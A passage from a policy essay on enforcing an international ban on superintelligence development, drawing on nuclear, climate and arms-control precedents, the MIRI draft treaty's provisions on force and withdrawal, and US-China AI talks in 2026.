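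Iran argues that whatever inspectors learned would reach the United States and might guide further attacks. This argument would suit a government with something to hide, but it is also plausible. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Arms Control Association considers Security Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the board's decision (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

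The bombing did more physical damage to the programme in twelve days than sanctions had done in years, and Iran has not tested a bomb. The attackers have also suffered serious harm. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that by late August the war was draining American military stocks and political support. Vice President Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections.

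A data centre would be an easier target than a plant under a mountain, and a country cut off from chip suppliers might need years to replace the hardware. But a trained model fits on a few hard drives, which are much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium. If an attack also ended inspections, other states might never learn whether a copy had survived.

### North Korea: sanctions that came too late

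North Korea's freeze on plutonium production collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea said it had served all but one day of that in 1993, before calling off an earlier withdrawal. The Security Council took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the council imposed sanctions within a week.

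The council tightened the sanctions repeatedly, but North Korea carried out five more tests, the last in September 2017. North Korea's first test was equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the last to more than a hundred thousand. The sanctions didn't cover most of the economy until 2017, when the council banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and tightly limited oil imports. North Korea's exports fell by more than 80% in 2018.

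The pressure may have helped to bring Kim Jong Un to talks. In February 2019 he offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex, but not to give up his weapons, if the council lifted most of the sanctions. The United States refused. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022. Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, used another veto in 2024 to end the work of the UN's sanctions monitors. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

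North Korea could hold out against sanctions partly because its leaders made the population bear the hardship. It also depended on China for nearly all its trade, and China feared North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. A state racing towards superintelligence might find a similar patron, especially one that hoped to share in the result.

Force was never an attractive alternative. In 1994 the United States drew up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, but Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders expected a war to kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. An attack became even more dangerous once North Korea had nuclear weapons. A successful AI project might similarly protect its owner, for example by providing superior cyberweapons, so other states could have very little time to act.

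### Iraq: coercion that worked without anyone knowing

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection, and said it would keep an embargo on most of its trade until it complied. Inspectors destroyed large stocks, but Iraq had secretly destroyed others without keeping proper records, so it could not prove they were gone. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and stayed away for almost four years.

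In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, their search team found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Sanctions and inspections had apparently succeeded, though the sanctions caused ordinary Iraqis great hardship. The governments applying them did not know they had succeeded, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

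### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to count how often sanctions have worked. They scored 204 episodes since the First World War on how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted and how much the sanctions contributed to that result.

| Goal of the sanctions | Episodes | Success rate |
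|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening the target's armed forces | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| Ending a military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| All goals | 204 | 34% |

The political scientist Robert Pape considers such figures far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 episodes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He found that military force had settled 18 of the others.

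Both counts leave out threats that succeeded without being carried out. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many successful attempts end at the threat stage, and that these bring larger concessions than imposed sanctions do. A government that expects sanctions to hurt more than the concession will give way early, so those that hold out until sanctions are imposed have usually decided they can bear them.

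Nicholas Miller found the same pattern in nuclear policy. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) concludes that sanctions have been ineffective at stopping weapons programmes already under way. But after the United States wrote automatic penalties into law in the late 1970s, countries that depended on it for trade or protection became less likely to start programmes. As a result, the usual targets of sanctions were isolated governments such as North Korea's, which made sanctions look less effective than they were.

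For an AI treaty, this evidence favours announcing severe, automatic sanctions before anyone breaks the ban. Such sanctions could deter the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia, which depend on foreign chips and customers, but would be much less likely to deter the United States or China. Even Russia, with a far smaller economy than either, has continued its war in Ukraine under some of the widest sanctions in history.

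### What Article XII would allow

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows force. Under Article XII, a party may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. The target can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the treaty. The actions may include cyberattacks, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware.

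Before attacking, a party should normally try trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but it may skip these steps in an emergency. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. The attacker may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish a list of the targets and the conditions for ending the attack. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, or once the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips.

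The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or respond with reprisals or sanctions. This promise would bind even a party whose own data centre had just been destroyed. The executive council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a party whose attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or poorly targeted.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave threats of force unspoken. They prefer to state them because a government that knows what to expect is less likely to gamble, and because written conditions make it harder to abuse force. States can already attack one another's data centres, and they would still be able to if the treaty didn't mention force.

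The conditions constrain a state least when it is deciding whether to attack. The attacker judges for itself whether its evidence is credible and whether there is an emergency, and nobody has to approve the attack in advance. The United States or China could then veto any finding against its own strike. The promise not to retaliate does not bind a state outside the treaty. A party that had been attacked would have to decide whether to hit back long before the review ended, and would probably dispute that the attack met the conditions.

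The draft cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Both show that states will use force against forbidden weapons programmes. But Iraq had ended its nuclear programme years before it was bombed, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the strikes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would deter one another from racing even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that rivals would see any country's bid for AI dominance as a threat to their survival and sabotage it, and that knowing this would keep every country from trying.

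A rival could begin sabotage with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, it could attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on the order of these steps in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their AI projects to avoid false alarms.

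Sabotage that often fails could still deter a state from cheating. Suppose a state would have a 90% chance of winning an AI race without interference. With the values in Aarne and Petrie's example, it would cheat, because cheating is the better choice whenever the chance of winning is above 74%. Sabotage with a one-in-five chance of stopping the project would cut the state's chance of winning to 72%, so the state would do better to comply. But if the state valued winning at 5 instead of 1.5, sabotage would need a better than three-in-four chance of success to deter it.

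Critics doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack first. That country must also guess when its rival's AI project is about to succeed, a judgment nuclear deterrence does not require. It loses if it waits too long, and it may start a war over a harmless project if it acts too early.

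Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise further problems in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), including that governments may know little about a rival's progress and that the effects of sabotage are uncertain. Stuxnet, a computer worm attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A state that expected sabotage could also keep backups, spread its chips over many sites or put them underground.

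Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or a sharp line, because large data centres are hard to hide and AI companies are easy to spy on. Both reasons are weaker for a secret state project, and the first weakens as dangerous training needs less compute. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) for clearer red lines, set early enough for a state to act in time. A treaty can supply these, since exceeding 10^24 FLOP or expelling inspectors is much easier to recognise than a bid for dominance. The threat of sabotage would therefore probably work better alongside a treaty than in place of one.

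### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on self-defence and asserts that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from an 1837 raid by British forces on an American steamer, the *Caroline*, which was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it feared would produce material for bombs. The Security Council, including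 the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

A training run would fit this test badly. It is not an armed attack, its owner may intend no harm, and nobody can say which run would produce superintelligence. Defenders of pre-emption answer that by the time the danger was obvious, it would be too late to act. The British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed in 2012 that imminence should depend partly on whether a state is likely to have another chance to defend itself. That reading would strengthen a state's case for using force in the last weeks of a dangerous run. Many others reject it because it would also give an excuse to any government that wanted to bomb a competitor.

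The parties could not solve this problem by agreeing among themselves, because the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. A party that accepts Article XII is perhaps consenting in advance to an attack on its territory, but lawyers disagree on whether such consent would be valid, particularly if its government objected at the time of the attack. This argument does not extend to non-parties, since they have not accepted the article.

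*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses the international law on using force to stop rogue AI. If a company or an escaped system, rather than the state itself, causes the danger and the local government wants to stop it, that government can invite other countries to help. If it refuses or cannot act, the United States and some other countries claim a right to use force on its territory, as they did against Islamic State in Syria. But they developed that claim for groups that had already carried out armed attacks.

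Sabotage that does not amount to force is easier to defend legally. When one state breaches a duty it owes to another, the injured state may respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement and perhaps some cyber operations. A state outside the treaty has not broken the ban, so states that sabotaged its work would need another argument, such as necessity in the face of grave and imminent peril.

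The soundest legal route is a Security Council decision, which can authorize sanctions or force without a prior armed attack. A decision would be easier to obtain than it was over Iran if the United States and China led the treaty together, because two of the five states with a veto would already support enforcement. The council could not act against either of them, or against a state that Russia, France or Britain chose to protect.

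### Mistakes, escalation and reluctant members

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms, because secret AI projects are rare among the buildings that resemble them. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 buildings that use a lot of power, and five of them hide forbidden clusters. The analysts recognise nine out of ten hidden clusters and wrongly suspect one harmless building in fifty. They would then suspect about 20 harmless buildings and four or five that hide clusters. If a government bombed every suspected building, about four in five of the buildings it hit would be harmless. Inspecting the suspected sites before any attack would prevent most of these errors. A refusal to admit inspectors would be some evidence of a hidden cluster, though honest governments may refuse too.

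A missile fired at a Chinese or American data centre could also start a war between nuclear powers. When American officials considered destroying China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, China had not yet tested a bomb. They sounded out the Soviet Union about helping but decided against an attack, and China eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A nuclear power does not always respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Russia did not when Ukraine destroyed or damaged some of its strategic bombers in June 2025. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and a government that believed its rival was about to take away its best chance of security might respond differently.

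Defenders of force reply that even a war might be a smaller risk than a rogue project with a real chance of causing human extinction. This argument depends on the attacker's estimate of the danger. Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that such a war would be as bad as a disaster caused by superintelligence. The strike is then justified only if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than 5 percentage points. A strike that only delayed the project by a year would help only if somebody used the extra time well.

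The threat of force could also keep states out of a treaty. A party that registered its clusters would give the United States and China the location of every significant data centre on its territory, which they could use to plan an attack. Iran now gives the same danger as its reason for excluding inspectors. Staying out would not protect a state legally, because Article XII also applies to non-parties, but it would let the state keep its sites secret.

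A promise not to attack registered sites would reduce this fear. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes. An AI treaty could protect registered data centres in the same way, as long as their governments admitted inspectors and switched off chips on request. The parties would give up little by promising this, because inspectors could stop forbidden work at these sites without a strike. The parties could still threaten force against hidden sites and against governments that expelled inspectors.

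## Who should join first, and what would keep them in?

The members of an AI treaty must together be strong enough to apply chip controls, trade penalties and inspections. The treaty could open to every country at once, begin with a small group that admits others later, or begin as an agreement between the United States and China that others can join.

### Three ways to begin

A universal treaty gives every government a say in the rules and leaves no country for forbidden projects to move to, but it is slow to negotiate and bring into force. Governments began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973 and finished in 1982, and it took effect in 1994. The United States, which objected to its rules on deep-sea mining, has not joined. As Barrett's theory predicts, a text that nearly 200 governments can accept may require little of them.

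A club can agree on demanding rules quickly and set conditions for admission. In 1947, 23 countries signed the trade agreement that grew into the World Trade Organization, which now has 166 members. Newcomers had to open their markets, and China negotiated for fifteen years before it joined in 2001. But a trade club can do well without a major economy, because its members gain from trading with one another. The United States and its allies could form a club to license and test AI, but they would be unlikely to ban superintelligence among themselves while China remained free to build it.

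An agreement between the United States and China needs only two governments, and it would bind the two that have the most to give up. Such a deal can bring in other countries, but it may not make the treaty demanding or keep its founders in. Climate policy offers a precedent. Presidents Obama and Xi announced their countries' emissions targets together in November 2014, and thirteen months later nearly every government adopted the Paris Agreement. But Paris lets each country choose its own target, and the United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026.

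The essay *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow AI progress alone, without negotiations, since by its account no other country can produce a frontier model. But China would catch up within months unless it slowed down too. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to use their talks to gain time, which it considers scarcer than chips, energy or money.

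### Whether a partial treaty can work

MIRI argues that a treaty can succeed without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Members would also bar their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere, so a laboratory could not escape the rules by moving abroad.

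The argument is plausible for a coalition that includes both the United States and China. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that the two have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the countries with the rest depend on one of them for trade or defence. The argument fails for a coalition without China, which designs and makes its own AI chips. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips have to be members. Its case for partial adoption is therefore a case for starting with the United States and China, and provides little support for other coalitions.

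### Rules written by two states

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, those two countries form the first executive council, because a small council can change the rules quickly. The council could invite other parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information. Any party could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them. All parties could attend a review conference every three years. Council members would fund the regular budget, which would spare poorer countries the expense but also leave them no financial leverage.

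Governments elsewhere could fairly complain that their two strongest competitors were writing rules for them. Such complaints can lead to concessions, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, under which five states would keep nuclear weapons and everyone else would give them up. Other governments demanded something in return, and Article VI now obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though it sets no deadline.

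The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, but all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers still have them, and China is building more. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the treaty's duty to negotiate disarmament includes concluding those negotiations. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

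This resentment has hardly reduced membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But resentment has made the rules harder to strengthen. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further nuclear restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil still has no Additional Protocol. Disarmament may be partly an excuse, since Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs, but the nuclear powers' failure to keep their promise to disarm makes that excuse easier to defend.

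An AI treaty would need strengthening far more often than a nuclear one, because training methods keep improving. The draft deals with this by letting the council amend the treaty over other members' objections. This shifts the dispute to when countries decide whether to join, because a cautious government will ask what it might later have to accept. The draft is fairer than the nuclear bargain in that its ceiling on training also applies to the United States and China, but members have an unequal say in decisions. Enlarging the council with elected seats would reduce this inequality but slow its decisions.

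### When the treaty should take effect

A minimum participation clause can in theory get a treaty past the tipping point where states gain more by joining than by staying out, but its effect in practice depends on which states' membership it requires.

| Treaty | What had to happen first | Time from opening for signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 20 months |
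| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, covering two thirds of world consumption | About 16 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Almost seven years |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Ratification by 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

After President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, its entry-into-force clause let Russia decide whether the treaty took effect. The United States accounted for 36% of the industrialised countries' emissions and Russia for 17%, so the other countries could reach the required 55% only if Russia joined. Russia bargained for larger credits for its forests, and in May 2004 the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified the protocol that November. The other parties had made concessions to a country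 whose target required no cuts, because its emissions were already about a third below their 1990 level.

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India objected during the negotiations that the requirement was an attempt to force it to join.

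The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its monitoring network has more than 300 stations, and by the end of 2025 North Korea was the only country to have openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. But its inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect, so any one of the nine can block inspections everywhere by not ratifying.

An AI ban should name the United States and China as countries that must join before it takes effect, because it would be pointless without either. Naming the Netherlands or South Korea as well would secure the chip supply, but it would let each of them bargain as Russia did. Requiring members to hold a set share of the world's computing capacity is harder to get right. The Paris Peace Forum puts the United States' share at 75% and China's at 15%, so a treaty requiring 80% could take effect without China. Only a threshold above 85% would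 guarantee that both had joined, and the shares change every year. It would be safer to name the United States and China and also require most of the main chip suppliers, without specifying which.

### Restraint between equals: the INF and New START treaties

Such a clause could bring the United States and China in together, but it could not keep them in, because no coalition of other countries could easily punish either. The closest precedent is arms control between Washington and Moscow, in which each side limited its weapons because it wanted the other to do the same.

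The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from each side watching the other's work. It was among the most far-reaching arms agreements ever made. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

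American intelligence later concluded that Russia began flight-testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned in 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said its range was under 500 kilometres, and in turn accused the United States of violations. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. Its formal reason for leaving was Russia's breach, but American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build hundreds of such missiles.

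New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both met the limits on time in 2018. After Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States withheld its own half-yearly figures and then its notices of missile movements, hoping that Russia would resume, but Russia did not. Both governments still said they would respect the limits, though the State Department's last detailed assessment found that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during part of 2024. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did, but the two sides had not formally agreed to this when the treaty expired in February 2026.

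In both cases, the parties kept to the limits for years without an outside enforcer, even after goodwill had faded, probably in part because building more weapons was expensive and gained them little. But they could no longer settle doubts about compliance after inspections ended under one treaty and the war in Ukraine badly damaged relations under the other. An AI treaty should therefore set no end date for inspections and should keep them as separate as possible from other disputes.

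Reciprocity may be weaker in AI for two reasons. First, exceeding New START's limits by fifty warheads would hardly have changed the balance of power, but a lead in superintelligence might. Second, the INF Treaty required both sides to destroy the missiles it banned, so either would have needed years to rebuild its forces, while the AI draft leaves the chips intact. Scher and colleagues concede that a state could resume training quickly, and that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might force it to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They kept the chips so that people could keep using existing models, and they rely on inspection and the will to enforce the ban to compensate for how quickly a state could resume training.

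### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk but have put very little in writing. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, an earlier attempt in Geneva in May 2024 suffered because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi had agreed to government talks on AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the main written result. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel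 for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text that contains the same two commitments but calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Neither the Chinese list nor the White House text limits which AI systems anyone may train.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next meeting that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

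Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was his own description of the agreement. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions a plan to draw up steps towards "strategic stability". A less promising report that day was Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

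Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the new rule limits Chinese companies' use of large data centres abroad and requires licences for certain exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

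### What each government stands to gain

China, in second place, would gain more from a freeze than the United States, which would give up its lead. Xi's support for cooperation is therefore weak evidence that he would admit foreign inspectors. Chinese state media and commentators say Washington is interested in talks because it fears China is gaining the advantage. Asia Times reports that they expect tighter American controls and believe these will push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

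Some domestic interests would make a ban easier for China to accept. The government's plans emphasise using AI throughout the economy, which is possible with existing models. The government also has experience controlling developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China has built the world's most detailed AI regulations over four years, requiring models to be registered and tested, without dramatically slowing innovation. An agreement that required registration and testing would therefore extend work that Chinese regulators already do.

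Enforcement would be harder where a local government had an interest in a laboratory's success. Chinese officials build careers on growth and prestige projects, so a city might shield such a laboratory from the national regulator. Some provinces similarly under-reported air pollution in the 2010s, until the central government sent its own inspectors. The national regulator answers to the Communist Party, so it could not stop the Party's leaders from breaking the treaty. China would also have less to lose by leaving the treaty as it made more of its own chips.

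American commitments have a different weakness. Presidents have left several arms treaties without asking Congress, so a new administration can undo an agreement within months. In December 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two thirds of the Senate, though no court has tested that law. A similar law for an AI treaty would make withdrawal harder and give China some assurance that the agreement would outlast an election.

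### Two recent departures

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol shows how easily a country can leave a treaty. Canada had promised to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government announced that it would withdraw, arguing that the protocol did not limit the United States or China, the largest emitters, and that staying in would require Canada to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign emissions credits.

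The protocol required a year's notice, so Canada's withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the target period ended. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada escaped that penalty by leaving, and a treaty whose penalties end with membership gives other members that miss their targets the same reason to leave. Other governments criticised Canada, but none imposed sanctions.

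Fear of Russia drove Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to give notice in 2025 that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Nobody penalised them for leaving, though they lost some of their standing as supporters of humanitarian law. Finland and Poland had also each destroyed about a million mines, which they would have to replace if they wanted them again. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

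About 165 countries belonged to the landmine treaty, but the five cared most about one country that had not joined. Members of an AI treaty would probably react the same way if a hostile neighbour were building superintelligence, however many other countries had joined.

### Leaving under Article XV

The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. It has no end date. Under Article XV, a party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording that nuclear and chemical weapons treaties also use. The party would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either move its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines abroad, into custody approved by the council, or have them made permanently unusable. Inspectors would certify that it could no longer build dangerous AI. If it tried to do so after leaving, it would still face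 sabotage or attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no real precedent for terms this strict.

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| Landmine treaty | 6 months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1 year | None before the protocol was three years old |
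| MIRI draft | 1 year | Give up large chip clusters and chipmaking machines |

A country with 100,000 H100s would forfeit chips worth about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, and the article offers no compensation. The order of events matters as much as the price because, on the assumptions used earlier, 20,000 H100s could complete about six training runs of 10^26 FLOP in the notice year. The first weeks should therefore be spent shutting the chips down, and the rest of the year moving them and settling accounts.

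These terms could work against a state that had a few clusters and depended on the other members, but they would hardly work against the United States or China. Nobody could remove either country's chips by force at an acceptable risk, and a government that was leaving the treaty to race would refuse to hand them over.

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger devices, none of which is in their draft:

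- Each of the two countries could hold a switch that permanently shut down the other's chip clusters.
- New chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several parties, who would stop approving them if the owner's government left.
- The two could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

A shared switch would make it possible to punish even the strongest states, but it would also be a powerful weapon. By the time a treaty took effect, hospitals, banks and armed forces might depend on those clusters. Either government could threaten to switch them off during a quarrel over Taiwan, and a hacker who stole the codes could switch them off too. Linking the switches, so that using one also shut down the user's own chips, would discourage blackmail. Locks that expire over several months would be safer still, because they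 would leave time to talk. Both depend on chip-level controls that a capable state could not defeat, which engineers have not yet built.

Data centres in third countries would need no new technology. But a host such as Malaysia might be afraid to seize American or Chinese property, and the owner's armed forces could not rely on chips they might lose in a crisis.

### Whether a costly exit holds states in or keeps them out

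If a treaty is hard to leave, a government has more reason to keep trying to make it work, but also more reason not to join. Suppose an AI treaty is worth 10 to a state as long as the others comply, but the state will want to leave if they stop. Leaving returns it to 0 if exit is free, but puts it at −15 under terms like those in Article XV.

| Chance that the others stop keeping the treaty | Value of joining, free exit | Value of joining, costly exit |
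|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 5 |
| 40% | 6 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | −2.5 |

If the risk of the treaty failing stays the same, making it harder to leave always makes joining less attractive, and above a 40% risk the state refuses to join. But the other members would also find it harder to leave, so the treaty may be less likely to fail. If this cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, the value of joining rises from 5 to 7.5, but if it cuts the risk only to 20%, the state gains nothing. Making the treaty harder to leave therefore attracts governments that believe it will keep their rivals in and deters those that don't, which is a reason to be sceptical of Article XV as long as it cannot keep the United States or China in.

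Real treaties give mixed evidence on strict exit rules. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights has no exit clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN refused to recognise the withdrawal. More than 170 states have joined regardless, but the treaty's enforcement is so light that a permanent promise may not worry them. The landmine treaty bars members from leaving during a war. In July 2025, Ukraine, unable to withdraw lawfully, announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not allow either. Governments can evidently accept a strict exit rule in peacetime and ignore it when they believe their survival is at stake.

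Exit terms would be easier to accept if a state had to give back only what it had gained by joining. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to demand the right to recover their equipment from a buyer that ended its safeguards agreement. Members of an AI treaty could require a departing state to return, for a fair price, the chips and machines it had bought under the treaty, and could keep inspectors at the clusters it had owned before joining. That would be less safe than Article XV, since the state would keep some chips. But more governments might agree to it, and within a few years the return rule would cover most of the working chips in many member states, as older ones wore out and were replaced.

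### Commitments in stages

The terms of exit could also become stricter as the treaty does. Scher and colleagues sketch a path from the present to their full agreement, which they offer as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. Other countries begin voluntary disclosures.
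3. They negotiate the ban and test ways to verify what chips are doing.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with a wider membership.

Two later stages cover research into making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, although the governments have not completed the first.

Early stages let each side learn whether the other keeps small promises before it risks a large one. They can also produce tools for later stages. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites a nuclear verification experiment that helped arms control progress. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests. The United States and China could try out chip monitoring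 at one commercial data centre each, without agreeing to any limit on training.

In the first two stages, members could leave at short notice and lose only the information and chip sales that membership brought. Governments would risk little by joining, and any that left early would reveal their intentions before other members depended on them. The duty to give up chips would begin only with the ban, when a member could do serious harm by leaving. The ban would need a participation clause naming the United States and China, so that neither had to stop first.

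The danger is that governments settle permanently at an easy stage. The ozone treaty moved from a framework without limits in 1985 to a full phase-out of CFCs in 1990. Nuclear arms control took far longer, with Washington and Moscow setting up their hotline in 1963 and signing the INF Treaty 24 years later. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, even a two-year delay would let a cluster one ninth the size produce the same model. Each stage should therefore have a deadline as well as conditions. For example, if the two governments have not tested verification by an agreed date, their leaders should have to meet and either start the tests or publicly explain why not.
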